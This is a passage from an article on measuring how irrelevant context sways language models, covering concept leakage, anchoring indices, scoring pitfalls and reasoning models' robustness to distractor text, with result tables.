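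The control prompts for koalas leave out the first sentence, so any general effect of adding a sentence could push the leak rate away from 50%. Mentioning another animal instead would be a better control. Chen and colleagues used better controls in a second experiment, on gender stereotypes, where they compared "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with "Someone was walking down the street". Across all models, concepts associated with women raised the share of replies that guessed a woman from 14.2% to 34.8%, even though the person only passed by a stereotyped place or object.

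They also measured the change in the log-odds of female over male pronouns, and reversed its sign for concepts associated with men. The change averaged 0.66 when the concept was merely present and 0.81 when the person engaged with it. They measured this in only four open-weight base models because it requires next-token probabilities.

With a well-matched control, the leak rate can show that a concept in the prompt changed the output, but it doesn't measure entrainment, which is a pull toward the prompt's own tokens. A model could often produce "eucalyptus", which wasn't in the prompt, without raising the score of "koalas". Gonen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama models leak more than their base versions, whereas Liu and Chu found almost no change in sentence-level entrainment. The two studies use different prompts, but their results give no reason to substitute one measure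 for the other.

Leakage can also persist when a model avoids the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested instructions to avoid a concept. The models largely stopped mentioning it, but their output remained closer to it in meaning than output from prompts without the concept. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) uses a second model to detect leakage. The first model receives a secret word and writes an unrelated creative text while trying to keep the word hidden. The second model then picks the secret from two options. If it is right more than 50% of the time, the texts contain some trace of the secret.

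### An index for irrelevant numbers

Numbers allow a finer measurement, because an estimate can move part of the way toward them. Psychologists call this anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, adapted a standard measure from human studies:

anchoring index = | (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) |

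In one question, they ask whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. Suppose the median answer is 1,800 after this high anchor and 1,000 after a low anchor of 500. The index is then (1,800 − 1,000) / (2,500 − 500) = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. Huang and colleagues cite values of about 0.4 to 0.6 for people.

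These anchors aren't clearly irrelevant. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords has hinted that 2,500 is a reasonable guess. Huang and colleagues therefore also used numbers from unrelated statements, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. They measure the effect of these with a relative error:

R-error = average of | answer with anchor − answer without | / answer without

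| Model | Anchoring index, higher-or-lower questions | R-error, irrelevant numbers | Irrelevant-number questions with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.394 | 0.270 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 0.114 | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 0.112 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.321 | 0.080 | 5.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 in thinking mode are reasoning models. Huang and colleagues count an effect as clear when the R-error exceeds 0.2 and a paired t-test gives p < 0.05.

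The R-error has two weaknesses. It ignores direction, so if the estimate for a pelican falls from 8 kg to 6 kg after the number 114, the error is 0.25 even though the answer moved away from the anchor. It also includes random variation. If a model's answers to the same question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%, two independent answers differ by about 11% on average. That is about the size of the R-errors for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, although Huang and colleagues remove extreme answers, which lowers the expected difference. The t-test helps rule out random differences, but not shifts away from the anchor.

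A better test would apply the anchoring index to the irrelevant numbers, for example by having the slot machine stop on 4 in one prompt and 114 in another. The index should keep its sign, which taking the absolute value discards. Because the added sentence would be nearly identical in both prompts, a consistently positive index would indicate that the number caused the change, even if the model never repeated it.

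Earlier evidence on irrelevant numbers is mixed. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found no consistent effect of irrelevant hints in the GPT models it tested, but suggests that random variation may have hidden one. For anchoring more generally, it reports an average anchoring index of about 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 in a human study.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) presents the same number either as the output of a random generator or as information from a reliable source. A model should ignore the number in the first case and use it in the second. The difference between the two indices would measure how well a model separates useful numbers from useless ones, much as the invented capital Orsk does for words. The study calculates its index on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that range from tens to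 millions.

Susceptibility also seems to depend on how strongly a model favours its answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while less confident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This would be expected if the anchor has to overcome the margin by which a model favours its answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) calculates how much the anchor contributes to the probabilities of possible answers, rather than looking only at the final estimate, but that again requires log-probabilities.

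### Two kinds of reply that are hard to score

Searching a reply for the distractor would miss wrong answers that don't contain it, such as $96 for Maria's soap. It would also wrongly count replies that mention the distractor only to explain why it doesn't matter. The other measures handle these two cases differently.

| Measure | Wrong answer without the distractor | Distractor mentioned only to dismiss it |
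|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | An error, with no identified cause | No error if the final answer is right |
| Repetitions to a flip | Not a flip to the chosen false answer | A false flip if a program only searches for the word |
| Distracting effect | Distraction, because the model didn't abstain | Distraction, unless the reply is "NO-RESPONSE" |
| Leak rate | Leakage if the meanings are close | Often false leakage, because the texts share a word |
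| Anchoring index | Part of any shift in the median | No effect if the program extracts the final estimate |

Chen and colleagues encountered the second problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their prompts began with "Complete the sentence:", and in about a third of its replies Gemini commented on the prompt or restated it. One reply began "This is a trick question!" and went on to discuss how horses eat. Such a reply looks similar to the concept because it mentions horses, even if the model has recognised that the concept is irrelevant. The researchers solved this by telling Gemini to write only the missing words.

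Longer replies need a different remedy. When Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a recipe to use with a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes "using your blue pan". The blueberries may be leakage, but "blue pan" only repeats the request. The researchers deleted such phrases before scoring and still found leak rates of 58% to 74%. Deleting fixed phrases wouldn't be enough for a reply that explains at length why a pan's colour doesn't affect the cooking.

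For reasoning models, the final answer and the reasoning should have separate scores, because a mention of the distractor in the reasoning may be a step toward rejecting it. To avoid interpreting such mentions, researchers can swap the distractor for another word and check whether the final answer changes.

### Reasoning models given irrelevant text

The clearest recent evidence comes from text with no meaning at all. Zhang and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made from random letters, before questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy barely changed for most models, but this hid gains on some questions and losses on others. If Δ_i is the change in the share of correct answers to question i, their measures are

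instability = average of |Δ_i| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = average fall on the 10% of questions with the largest falls

Suppose the share rises by 40 points on one question out of ten, falls by 40 on another and stays the same on the rest. Average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40. Random sampling also creates differences between runs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how large both measures would be if the context had no effect, and subtract those estimates. The figures below are for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with reasoning turned off.

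| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Increasing GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation. Increasing effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few of the calculation errors that irrelevant text had caused before, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

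Zhang and colleagues conclude that copying from the prompt can't fully explain these errors. That seems right, because an invented word is never a plausible answer, so making it more likely wouldn't by itself turn one real answer into another. But their result is compatible with another effect found in the logit studies, where a random word usually also lowers the correct token's score. Their measures average over ten different texts, so they show whether adding text helped or hurt but don't link the change to any token.

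*Lost in the Noise* reports much larger losses from meaningful text. It took tasks from eleven datasets and added random documents, unrelated chats or misleading passages written to resemble the question. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chats and 48.0 with the misleading passages. The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is relative and comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3.

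Those averages are harmonic means, which give the most weight to the lowest scores. Much of the drop comes from one customer-service task, where the small model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same eleven scores, performance still falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

*Lost in the Noise* also claims that merely random text can undermine a model's alignment, but the evidence it cites comes from its test of the misleading passages. In the paper's results, those passages lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on a test of social bias from 94.0 to 60.5, while random documents lowered it only to 90.0 and unrelated chats to 84.0.

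The two studies differ on whether more reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues found that some reasoning reduces instability, while *Lost in the Noise* reports that accuracy declines as models use more reasoning tokens on prompts with distractors. The studies used different kinds of text, which could explain the difference. A model has nothing to reason about in invented words, but it can build on the claims in a misleading passage, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. Part of the decline could also come from harder questions, which tend to require longer reasoning and produce more errors.

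Results on images give some support to the first explanation. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models were consistently more sensitive to meaningful distractions than their base models. When the images were merely corrupted, the two kinds of model were almost equally robust.

One could test the explanation for text by running the number swap from the soap problem at several levels of reasoning effort. If more reasoning makes models build on irrelevant claims, changing the stray number should change their wrong answers more often as reasoning effort increases.
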